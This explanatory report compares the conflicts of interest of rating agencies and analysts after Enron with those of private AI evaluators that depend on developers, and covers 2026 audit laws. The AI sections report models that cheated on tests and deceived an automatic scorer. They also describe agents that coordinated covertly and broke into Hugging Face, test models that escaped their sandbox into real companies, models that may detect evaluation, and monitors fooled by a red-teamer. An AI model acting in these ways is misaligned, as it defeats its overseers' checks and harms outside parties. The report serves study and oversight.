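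*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) came closer to isolating the effect of banking fees. It compared recommendations from November 2000 to August 2002 with those from September 2002 to December 2004. In the first period, analysts whose firms had recently underwritten a company's securities were more likely than other analysts to rate its stock a buy. In the second, that difference had largely disappeared. A change in market sentiment should have affected both groups, so this is good evidence that banking ties had inflated ratings. The evidence that the rules stopped the inflation is weaker, because there was also less underwriting to compete for after the boom. Analysts with banking ties were also still reluctant to issue negative ratings.

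GAO described two more studies with less clear-cut results. Chih-Ying Chen and Peter Chen, using data from 1994 to 2005, found that recommendations had been more favourable where the analyst's employer earned underwriting business. This relationship weakened after the 2002 rules but did not vanish. Yuyan Guan and two colleagues compared ratings of the same shares between 1998 and 2007 and found that, after the reforms, analysts at the settlement banks were harsher than analysts elsewhere. If the analysts elsewhere were unbiased, those at the settlement banks had overcorrected, perhaps to look independent. If the analysts elsewhere were still too optimistic, those at the settlement banks may have become more accurate.

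### Whether the advice became more useful

GAO reviewed ten before-and-after studies, including the one by Kadan and his colleagues. They agree that analysts became less biased, but not that their advice became more useful:

| Question | Studies that examined it | Studies that found an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Were recommendations less optimistic? | 6 | 5 |
| Did banking ties influence them less? | 2 | 2 |
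| Did they fit analysts' own earnings forecasts better? | 2 | 2 |
| Were the earnings forecasts more accurate? | 2 | 1 |
| Did investors earn more by following recommendations? | 3 | 1 |
| Did investors learn more from them? | 4 | 1 |

An analyst whose earnings forecast makes a share look cheap should recommend it. In data from 1993 to 2005, Ran Barniv and his colleagues found that before Regulation FD, analysts on average gave worse recommendations to shares that looked cheap on their own forecasts. This inverse relationship weakened after Regulation FD and turned positive after the rules of 2002 and 2003, which suggests that analysts had begun to base their recommendations on their forecasts. However, Regulation FD took effect within months of the market's peak, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of the rules from those of the crash.

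Kadan and his colleagues found that analysts were issuing fewer buy recommendations and more holds and sells. Buys had become more informative, but holds and sells had become less so, and recommendations overall were less informative than before.

This can happen even if every analyst is honest. Suppose an analyst ranks twenty companies and rates the best fourteen "buy" and the rest "hold". A client who sees a buy learns only that the company is in the top fourteen. If the analyst's firm then asks for more balanced ratings and she issues eight buys, eight holds and four sells, a buy means more, but a sell means only that the company is in her bottom four. When sells were very rare, an analyst who issued one had usually found something seriously wrong, as Carol Coale had at Enron.

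The study by Barber and his colleagues supports this explanation. It covered 438,000 recommendations from 463 firms, according to the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better*. Buy recommendations from the firms that issued the fewest outperformed those from the firms that issued the most by half a percentage point a month. For downgrades to hold or sell, the firms that issued the most buys had the advantage, by almost as much.

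Before the settlement, analysts issued 85 percent of their recommendations on a five-step scale, according to Gokkaya, Liu and Stulz. Many firms then changed to three steps, and analysts started to mark their favourite shares as "top picks", which in effect restored the "strong buy". *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?* found that these were more likely to be shares of banking clients, but that they were still worth more to investors than ordinary buys. Professional investors, unlike private ones, could tell good top picks from bad.

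The amount that better advice could have helped depends on which investors had believed the old advice. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, found that investors discounted conflicted analysts' views even during the boom, so the market as a whole was not misled. Another study in GAO's review, by Gus De Franco and two colleagues, found that biased recommendations at the settlement banks had moved money from individual investors to institutions. Both findings can be true, because if professionals discount a "buy" and sell to individual investors who take it literally, the share price may be about right and the individual investors still lose. A money manager told GAO that research after the reforms was more independent but not necessarily better.

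### The end of the settlement

FINRA and the SEC told GAO that they considered the reforms effective, partly because they had found few serious breaches. Between 2005 and 2010, FINRA and its predecessors carried out 791 examinations that covered the research rules and found deficiencies in 309. Most of the deficiencies were technical, although one settlement bank had failed to block electronic messages between bankers and analysts for almost nine months. The number of examinations with deficiencies fell from 79 in 2005 to 23 in 2010 only because FINRA examined fewer firms. The proportion with deficiencies was about 35 percent in both years.

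The settlement's rules on research are no longer in force. A court removed some of them in March 2010, and the banks asked in June and December 2025 to end the rest. The SEC consented on 5 December, citing a 2015 FINRA rule that covered the same conflicts. The court granted the request in Merrill's case on 16 December, and FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, confirmed in *Time to Move On* that the court had approved the changes.

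Under the FINRA rule, bankers still may not supervise analysts, review their drafts or influence their pay, and analysts still may not solicit banking business. The rule also covers more than 250 firms outside the settlement. The main safeguard lost is the requirement that someone chaperone every conversation between a banker and an analyst. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected in the *Wall Street Journal* that the change might corrupt analysts again.

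Cook answered with a 2014 case in which FINRA punished firms whose analysts had improperly helped them compete for a share offering. Some of the firms were settlement banks and some were not, so the settlement had not prevented the misconduct. This is a fair argument that the settlement's extra restrictions added little, but the case also shows that banking fees could still tempt analysts under either set of rules more than ten years after the reforms.

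### Rating agencies after Enron

Congress was much gentler with the rating agencies, and in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act it only ordered the SEC to study them. The study, dated 24 January 2003 (SEC, *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*), discussed conflicts of interest, access to information and the barriers facing new agencies. It mostly raised questions for further consultation and imposed no new duties.

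Ratings nevertheless seem to have improved. Mei Cheng and Monica Neamtiu (2009), in *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in Credit Rating Properties*, compared corporate bond ratings before and after the summer of 2002. Afterwards, agencies downgraded companies further ahead of default, and their ratings were more accurate and less volatile. Normally an agency that reacts faster must accept more false alarms or more reversals. The agencies improved on all three measures, which suggests they could have done better before 2002 by working harder, as the Senate staff had concluded about Enron.

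Cheng and Neamtiu attributed the improvement to criticism and the threat of regulation, which fits Steven Schwarcz's argument that agencies protect their reputation. But the agencies also had better information, because Sarbanes-Oxley made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and required companies to explain their off-balance-sheet arrangements. If Enron's ratings were wrong mainly because its disclosures were false, more honest disclosures would improve ratings even if the agencies worked no harder. The economy was also recovering, and failing companies may be easier to spot when few of them fail. The study can't fully separate these causes.

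The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 changed how an agency became an NRSRO. Congressional Research Service (2024) describes the SEC's old approach as "we know it when we see it". Under the act, an agency registers by submitting information including its methods, its organisational structure and statistics on its ratings' performance. The SEC gained powers to examine agencies and punish them, but the act forbids it to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

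Congress mainly wanted more competition among rating agencies, but agencies that compete for borrowers' fees may do so by being lenient. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) tested this in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, using Fitch's growth into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. Where Fitch gained market share, the other two agencies' ratings rose, corresponded less closely to bond yields, and became worse at predicting default.

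This supports the view that the established agencies could resist pressure from individual borrowers partly because borrowers had no alternative agency. However, Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang (2015) argued that differences between industries affect both Fitch's market share and the ratings. When they accounted for these differences, they found no evidence that competition had inflated ratings.

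### The mortgage ratings of 2004 to 2008

While their corporate ratings improved after Enron, the agencies made much larger mistakes on mortgage securities. Banks create these bonds by pooling thousands of home loans and dividing the payments into slices, with the safest slices paid first. In 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given that grade that year. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, published these figures in 2011 and called the three agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown".

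The reforms had hardly affected the rating of mortgage securities. The new registration system took effect in June 2007, after the agencies had rated most of the securities that failed. Corporate ratings had improved where senators and journalists were examining them, but few outsiders were examining mortgage ratings.

The fees also worked differently, because a few investment banks created most mortgage securities and each brought the agencies a steady stream of deals, whereas each ordinary borrower paid only a tiny part of an agency's income. A bank could also ask several agencies for their likely grades and choose the most favourable, or redesign the security until it just qualified for the grade it wanted. The Senate staff had doubted that fees influenced ratings, since borrowers had few alternatives, but that reasoning was much weaker for mortgage securities.

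But fees cannot explain the whole error. The agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once, and an agency paid by investors could have used the same optimistic assumptions. Many banks that could analyse the loans themselves kept large amounts of these securities and lost heavily on them.

### Dodd-Frank and the refusals of July 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 addressed Frank Partnoy's complaint that regulations had given ratings their power. It required every federal agency to review its rules and remove references to ratings. The work was slow. In June 2023, as Egan-Jones pointed out, an SEC commissioner was still issuing a statement about ending the reliance on ratings. The act did not change private contracts, state laws or the capital rules for insurers. A downgrade therefore has less legal effect than it did for Enron, but it can still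 force some investors to act.

Dodd-Frank also ended the agencies' exemption from Regulation FD. This probably had little effect, because a company may still give private information to anyone who agrees to keep it confidential. The act did not give agencies the power to compel answers, so an agency in Moody's position in 2000 would still depend on what Enron chose to include in its "kitchen sink" disclosure.

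Dodd-Frank's changes to liability were more serious. Investors suing an agency for fraud previously had to show that it knew its rating was misleading or recklessly ignored the truth. Under the act, they could instead allege that it had knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation of the facts. This standard is much closer to the failures over Enron, whose proxy statement S&P's analysts had not read.

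The act also repealed the part of Rule 436 that had let companies quote an NRSRO's rating in their offering documents without the agency's consent. Agencies now had to consent and accept liability as experts, which Moody's, S&P and Fitch refused to do.

Most companies could leave the ratings out. Issuers of asset-backed securities (bonds backed by pools of debt such as car loans and credit card balances) could not, because SEC rules required them to disclose any rating on which a public sale depended. They could not legally include the ratings either, so new public sales came to a halt. Ford's finance company asked the SEC for help. On 22 July, the day after President Obama signed the act, the SEC's staff said they would not take action against issuers that left out the ratings. The relief was to last six months, but in November the staff extended it indefinitely.

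The agencies kept rating the securities and investors kept using the ratings, but the liability no longer applied because the ratings were left out of the offering documents. The episode therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the threat of being sued as an expert would make an agency more careful. It does show how much bargaining power the agencies had, since sellers needed their ratings so badly that the SEC gave way within a day.

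### What the new liability did to ratings

In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang studied corporate bond ratings before and after the act. They found lower ratings, more false warnings and downgrades that were less informative to investors, but no sign that ratings had become more accurate.

The study's explanation is that agencies had become more anxious to protect themselves. An agency that expects trouble over a high rating that fails, but not over a low rating that proves unnecessary, will tend to give low ratings. Investors then learn less from a downgrade, because it may reflect the agency's caution rather than any change at the company. The effect was strongest in industries where Fitch had a small market share, which the study took as a sign that Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect there.

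Dimitrov and his colleagues counted a junk rating as a false warning if the issuer did not default within a year. Most junk-rated companies do not default that soon, so even a perfectly judged rating will often count as false, especially in a recovery such as the one after 2009. The study controlled for the business cycle and for differences between companies, and weaker reactions to downgrades also suggest that agencies became more defensive. But agencies that had just been humiliated over mortgages might have become cautious without any new law. The study is therefore stronger evidence of a shift toward defensive ratings than of liability alone having caused it.

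On 8 November 2001, Moody's had to decide whether to cut Enron to junk. A more defensive agency would probably have done so sooner. It would also have been more willing to downgrade a sound company with the same rating triggers, which might then have failed because of the downgrade.

### Rating agencies today

The SEC now examines every NRSRO annually instead of about every five years. Its staff published their latest report on the agencies in April 2026. New agencies have registered but have taken little business from the old ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, there were ten NRSROs in March 2024, and Moody's, S&P and Fitch earned 91 percent of the revenue. In 2005, before the law intended to increase competition, the three had 95 percent of the market. According to SEC figures that Egan-Jones quoted in March 2026, S&P accounted for 50 percent of ratings and Moody's for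 31.7 percent.

The SEC is not allowed to judge whether a rating is right, so its examiners check whether agencies follow their own procedures. In 2013 they found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods when setting ratings, according to Carrier Management (2013). Four of the smaller agencies had not separated their analysts from their business staff, as the research settlement had required the big banks to do ten years earlier.

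Another of the SEC's annual reports described an agency that had delayed downgrading several complex securities so that the issuers could restructure them and avoid the downgrade, according to GlobalCapital's *SEC Cites Compliance Concerns At Credit Raters*. Moody's had done something similar for Enron when it held back a downgrade to junk while Dynegy and the banks improved the merger terms. Such a delay may be harmless if the changes make the debt safer, but anyone who buys in the meantime relies on a rating that the agency no longer believes.

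## Private evaluators of AI models and their dependence on developers

A private AI evaluator is a non-government organisation, separate from the developer, that tests an AI model or reviews the developer's safety work. Like a rating agency, it gives outsiders an opinion on something they can't inspect, and it usually needs help from the company it is judging. Rating agencies must now follow SEC rules on fees and conflicts of interest, but evaluators mostly agree terms with each developer, so these vary a good deal.

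### Who pays, who gives access and who approves

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI systems. Donations pay for nearly all of its work, but it has taken no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has pointed out that this is expensive because METR competes with those companies for staff. Donors have covered the cost so far, and they committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

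METR accepts free use of developers' models, and only the developer can supply a model it hasn't released. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports since March 2023, twelve done in partnership with a developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. Those three are like the unsolicited rating Moody's gave a Colorado school district, but an evaluator can do this only with a model that is already available.

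Developers also control what METR may publish from their confidential information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, in early 2026. METR wrote a private report for each company and needed that company's approval to publish non-public evidence. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the METR researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This helps prevent leaks, but fewer colleagues can challenge a finding.

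Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, calls the models' developers its customers in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release.

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and builds tests for models. It gets most of its funding from donations but also does contract work for developers. Apollo Research also tests advanced models. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. That legal form would allow Apollo to charge developers, but it doesn't show whether Apollo does so or on what terms.

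| Evaluator | Who pays | Who gives access, and to what | Who may approve or delay publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors; a small contract with the European AI Office; free model use from developers | Developers: unreleased models, their written reasoning, some internal records | Developers, for anything that depends on non-public information |
| Irregular | Developers | Developers: unreleased models, with safeguards switched off for some tests | No stated veto, but Irregular timed its account of the 2026 incidents to follow its customers' statements |
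| Epoch AI | Mainly donors; developers for some projects | Developers, under agreements that Epoch promises to disclose | Epoch looks for full editorial independence when it chooses partners |
| Apollo Research | Not established | Not established | Not established |

### METR's three answers on GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model, and tried to measure its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. It exploited faults in the tests or used methods the instructions prohibited.

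The result therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. The table shows its success rate under each scoring rule, beside the estimates that METR (2026) published for Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | METR's estimate for Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
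| Counts as failure | 3 of 10 (30%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 3 of 6 (50%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | 7 of 10 (70%) | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of METR's three estimates is about 24 times the lowest, and the widest interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. METR published all three and called none of them robust. Its standard method treats cheating as failure, so it could have published 11.3 hours and mentioned the other two in a footnote.

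The rating agencies published a single grade for Enron without seeing the company's trading figures, and never threatened to withdraw it. A letter grade has no confidence interval, so investors who relied on Enron's BBB+ could not see how much evidence was missing.

METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR could not verify those scores with its own measurements, so it depended on OpenAI for them much as the rating agencies depended on Enron. METR concluded only that Sol fell short of "Critical", the top level of risk in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) went further two weeks later and put Sol below "High", the next level down, for the ability to improve AI itself.

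OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions at their request. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had also rejected the title of auditor for its earlier work, in a statement excerpted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. A reader who sees only the headline finding will miss these unusually frank warnings.

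### METR and Redwood's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI learned of the breach a week later. It asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

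Two METR employees and one from Redwood did the work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their terms:

- OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records were from 7 July onwards.
- The investigators had seven questions to answer about what the agents did and why. Six closely matched questions that METR had proposed for such cases, and OpenAI added one about whether the test itself had contributed.
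- They could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well OpenAI responded. The agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July, was also out of scope.
- METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could always describe the general scope and terms.

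The first visit lasted two days, and OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had also closed that model to its own researchers.

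METR then tested whether the records were complete. It picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. From this it estimated that the records covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on their main message board. S&P did not test whether Enron's "kitchen sink" presentations were complete.

The records also corrected the public account of the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI's first disclosure said that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. About 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, though OpenAI meant to keep them apart,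 and about 700 joined the attack.

The independent investigation of OpenAI's products involved far too much text for the investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also an OpenAI product. Sol had taken part in the incident, and at least 122 of the transcripts recorded its own behaviour. METR warned that the AI assistants made errors, some of which the investigators probably missed, and that the assistants' biases had likely influenced the investigators' impressions.

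The part of the report most relevant to independence is a footnote in which METR wrote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that the report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in the future. METR said these considerations had affected its judgment calls in drafting and editing, but it stood by its conclusions. None of the rating agencies' witnesses made a similar concession to the senators in 2002.

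Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) described criticism of the short visits and narrow scope. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, one reader blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the same sort of access to evidence as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

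OpenAI's defenders could answer that the company did not have to give outside investigators access, and that it supplied more when they complained. Enron, by contrast, never gave the agencies its trading figures. But OpenAI also published its own account on the same day. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that METR and Redwood's assessment informed its analysis, which might lead a reader to think that METR and Redwood had checked that analysis. They had not seen the report before it came out, and their terms did not include confirming its claims.

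OpenAI later gave outsiders access to the systems it uses to monitor its own agents, one of the subjects left out of the July terms. One employee from METR and one from Redwood tested the systems for three weeks, and METR announced on 22 October that they had found new weaknesses.

### Irregular's tests and the companies they reached

During some of Irregular's tests in 2026, models from four developers reached the public internet and gained access to real companies' systems. Irregular had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake. In one scenario, the fictional company the models were supposed to attack also had the same name as a real one.

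| Developer | When it became public | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to review its own tests |
| OpenAI | Early August | OpenAI |
| Meta | 5 August | Meta |
| Google | 18 September | Google, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it |

Anthropic found three incidents and described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor the affected companies had noticed anything until that week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic then informed the evaluator, Irregular, so in this case the developer discovered the evaluator's mistake.

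Meta announced its incident the following Wednesday (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026), a day after it launched its first coding agent (Osmonbekov, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, 2026). The timing may be a coincidence, but it shows that the developer chose when its customers found out.

Google took the longest to confirm its incidents publicly. Its model entered three companies' systems in May, and Irregular told Google in late July, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Google informed the companies and the federal authorities but not the public. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reported that Google considered public disclosure unnecessary because the model had stopped by itself and done no harm. Google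 confirmed the incidents on 18 September, about seven weeks after Irregular told it, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

Google's reasons deserve some weight, since companies do not announce every harmless fault. However, Google alone judged how serious the incidents were, and they concerned the safety of its own product. Enron similarly told the rating agencies that its lost equity was an accounting adjustment.

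Irregular published its own account later in August, when three of the four developers had spoken. It said it had waited until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly. By then it had told Google about the May incidents, but Google had not announced them. Perhaps Irregular did not consider Google relevant to the case it was describing, although press accounts of Google's incidents describe a very similar scenario. Whatever the reason, anyone who read the post in August could reasonably have concluded that only three developers were involved.

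The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports experts' criticism of Irregular's post. Irregular argued that the cases were one incident because they had the same cause. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that several incidents can share a cause. He also complained that outsiders could not check anything in the post. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported similar problems in its own tests that month and gave the number of incidents, the models involved and the times of detection.

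Irregular said that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At that rate, someone who read 500 complete logs chosen at random would have had less than a 5 percent chance of finding one, so manual checks understandably missed them. However, disconnecting a test from the internet does not require reading logs. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called this a basic control measure in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). An unnamed person cited in the same article said that Irregular had since cut off internet access completely.

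Irregular had reason to write a vague report, because its customers might not have wanted more detail and a full account would have described its own mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with Irregular during their investigations. Globes, citing CNBC, named only Irregular, METR and Apollo as examples of the few organisations able to do such advanced tests, so a developer unhappy with one of them has few alternatives. The rating agencies also kept their customers after Enron, partly because those customers had few alternatives.

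### OpenAI's money and Epoch's mathematics test

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI uses to compare AI models. OpenAI, whose models are among those tested, funded its development, and Epoch disclosed this only after it had announced the test.

A developer's access to a benchmark's problems is a bigger concern than its funding of the benchmark. Suppose a model can solve 10 of 100 math problems without having trained on the answers. If its developer had trained it on the answers to 20 of the 100, it would solve those 20 and about 8 of the remaining 80, and its score would rise from 10 to 28 percent with no improvement in its mathematics. This example is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers, but readers need to know who has seen the problems to judge a score.

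Epoch's present policy addresses much of this complaint. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the work for OpenAI and commits Epoch to disclosing research sponsorship and agreements on access to data. It also says that before accepting a project, Epoch considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. But the list may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000, and it gives amounts for most donations but none for work done for developers.

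OpenAI has remained a client. Epoch's list for 2026 includes an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI and work on a related set of unsolved problems. Google DeepMind and xAI have also commissioned evaluations from Epoch. Because Epoch discloses these ties, readers can take them into account. The 2002 rules on share research required analysts to disclose their conflicts of interest for the same purpose. But disclosure works only if it comes before readers rely on the result.

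### Fees, access and fear compared

Irregular could be more dependent on each customer's fees than Moody's was. Moody's could easily afford to lose the fee for an ordinary bond issue, but only a few developers make the most advanced AI models. Any firm with fewer than ten customers must earn more than 10 percent of its revenue from at least one of them, which would exceed the SEC's limit for rating agencies. A private firm that tests these models for a fee could therefore hardly comply with such a rule.

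METR and Epoch avoid much of this by relying on donors. The rating agencies gave up on subscribers because people who could read a report for free had no reason to pay for it, whereas a donor pays so that everyone can read it. Donors can create their own dependence, though. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than 90 percent of the donations for which Epoch gives amounts. It has no model to promote, but an evaluator could still hesitate to publish something that its main donor would dislike. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, so it gains a little when the industry it measures does well.

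Developers have power even over an evaluator that takes no money from them, because they control access to their models. An equity analyst shut out by a company could still read its filings, but an evaluator cannot test an unreleased model without access to it. METR's concern about discouraging future invitations is therefore closer to an analyst's fear of losing contact with management than to a credit rating agency's interest in fees.

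Evaluators also have less freedom to publish than the agencies had. Enron could appeal a rating but not veto it, whereas OpenAI could have blocked any of METR's conclusions about Sol that relied on confidential information. A developer without that right might share much less. S&P accepted a similar bargain when it kept Enron's Osprey and Marlin arrangements secret, but it could still publish its rating.

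The rating agencies had reason to fear that downgrading Enron would itself cause a default. An evaluator of AI models has much less reason to fear a similar effect, because a poor test result doesn't make a developer's debts fall due. It may delay a product or embarrass the company, but it would not make the model more dangerous. This should make it easier for an evaluator to report poor results.

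### Testing a model and rating a company

Unlike Enron's raters, an evaluator of AI models can run the thing it is judging. METR can give a model hundreds of tasks, change the conditions and try again, whereas S&P could not put Enron through a crisis several times to see how often it paid its debts. METR can test a developer's safeguards in the same way. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an exercise in which a METR researcher played a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort, though monitors that also read his notes would have caught him almost at once.

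However, a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and warned that if future models show fewer bad tendencies, they may only have learned to avoid detection. Enron allegedly staged a show for analysts visiting its trading floor in 1998. Its employees would have needed to plan that show, but a model could learn such behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

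METR believes that tests before release can't rule this out, and that evaluators need deep access to a developer's internal systems. That again makes them dependent on the developer. In its October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR assumed that many of the company's answers were in good faith, and it thought its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

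Rating agencies also have a track record that evaluators lack. Moody's could count how many of the companies it rated Ba defaulted within ten years, and economists could use such counts to compare agencies. An evaluator's judgment that a model is safe enough has no set date by which it can be proved right or wrong. If nothing goes wrong, the evaluator may have been right, or the model may never have faced a situation that would have revealed the danger.

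The attack on Hugging Face is about the closest equivalent to a default so far. In its June report on Sol, METR was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught and reported the model's bad behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. Less than three weeks later, Sol and another OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to find out. OpenAI's agents had also been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. METR's June report did not mention this, and OpenAI may not have discovered it by then.

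This counts against METR's reassurance, but less heavily than Enron's bankruptcy counted against its BBB+ rating. METR was writing about how OpenAI monitored the models its own staff used, whereas the attack happened during a test, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. One event is also little evidence of how often METR is wrong, and fifteen evaluation reports in three and a half years are too few for the kind of statistics the agencies showed the Senate.

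Nobody makes money by finding that an AI evaluator was too lenient. In Enron's case, James Chanos could read the company's filings and short its shares, and Off Wall Street could sell its sceptical research to subscribers. A short seller can bet against Google or Meta, but their share prices depend on much more than one model's test results. An unreleased model also has no public filings for sceptics to study. Journalists have done some of this checking, and the *Wall Street Journal* got Google to confirm what Irregular had known since at least July.

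## Laws and pledges on outside AI audits in 2026

METR and Irregular test AI models on terms they negotiate with each developer. In 2026, lawmakers and companies began to set some of those terms in advance. Illinois passed a law requiring large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and California created an official status for auditors. Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. The table compares these arrangements with the position of the rating agencies when Enron failed.

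| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | Access | Who receives the findings | What follows from a bad finding | Who checks or can sue the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating agencies, 2001 | The borrower | Private figures, if the borrower agreed to supply them | The public, as a letter grade | Fewer investors may buy the bonds; debts may fall due | SEC, about every five years; lawsuits rarely succeeded |
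| Illinois SB 315 | The developer; pay may not depend on the result | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy | Publication; possible fines for the violation | No licensing; no private lawsuits under the act |
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an assessment; pay may not depend on the result | No right of access | Not specified | No penalty; the audit may count as evidence in court | A state agency, which can withdraw the auditor's status |
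| California AB 1405 | Not specified, but presumably the audited company | No right of access; the auditor must report gaps | The audited company | No penalty | A state agency, which can strike the auditor off and refer the case to the Attorney General |
| White House accord | The company; payment not specified | Not specified | A committee of the company's board | The committee has the problem fixed | Nobody named |
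| Embedded evaluators | The company hosts them; payment not established | Inside the company; extent not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

### The compulsory audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state Senate had voted for it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

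The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Every year, an independent auditor must check whether the developer has complied.

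Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor mainly judges whether the developer follows its own framework, so a developer could pass with a weak one. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer defines a dangerous capability, but the developer decides what counts as dangerous. SEC examiners face a similar limit when they inspect rating agencies.

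The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of anything the developer publishes. S&P never had such a right at Enron. But the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. Without notes, an auditor will find it hard to notice that a document from March contradicts one from September. The act also doesn't list refusing access among the violations that can lead to a fine, so the Attorney General would have to argue that an audit without access is not the audit the law requires.

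The finished report covers any material deviations and their causes, the developer's internal controls, and the methods and information the auditor used. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may first redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe and justify the redactions. The Attorney General is also entitled only to a redacted version.

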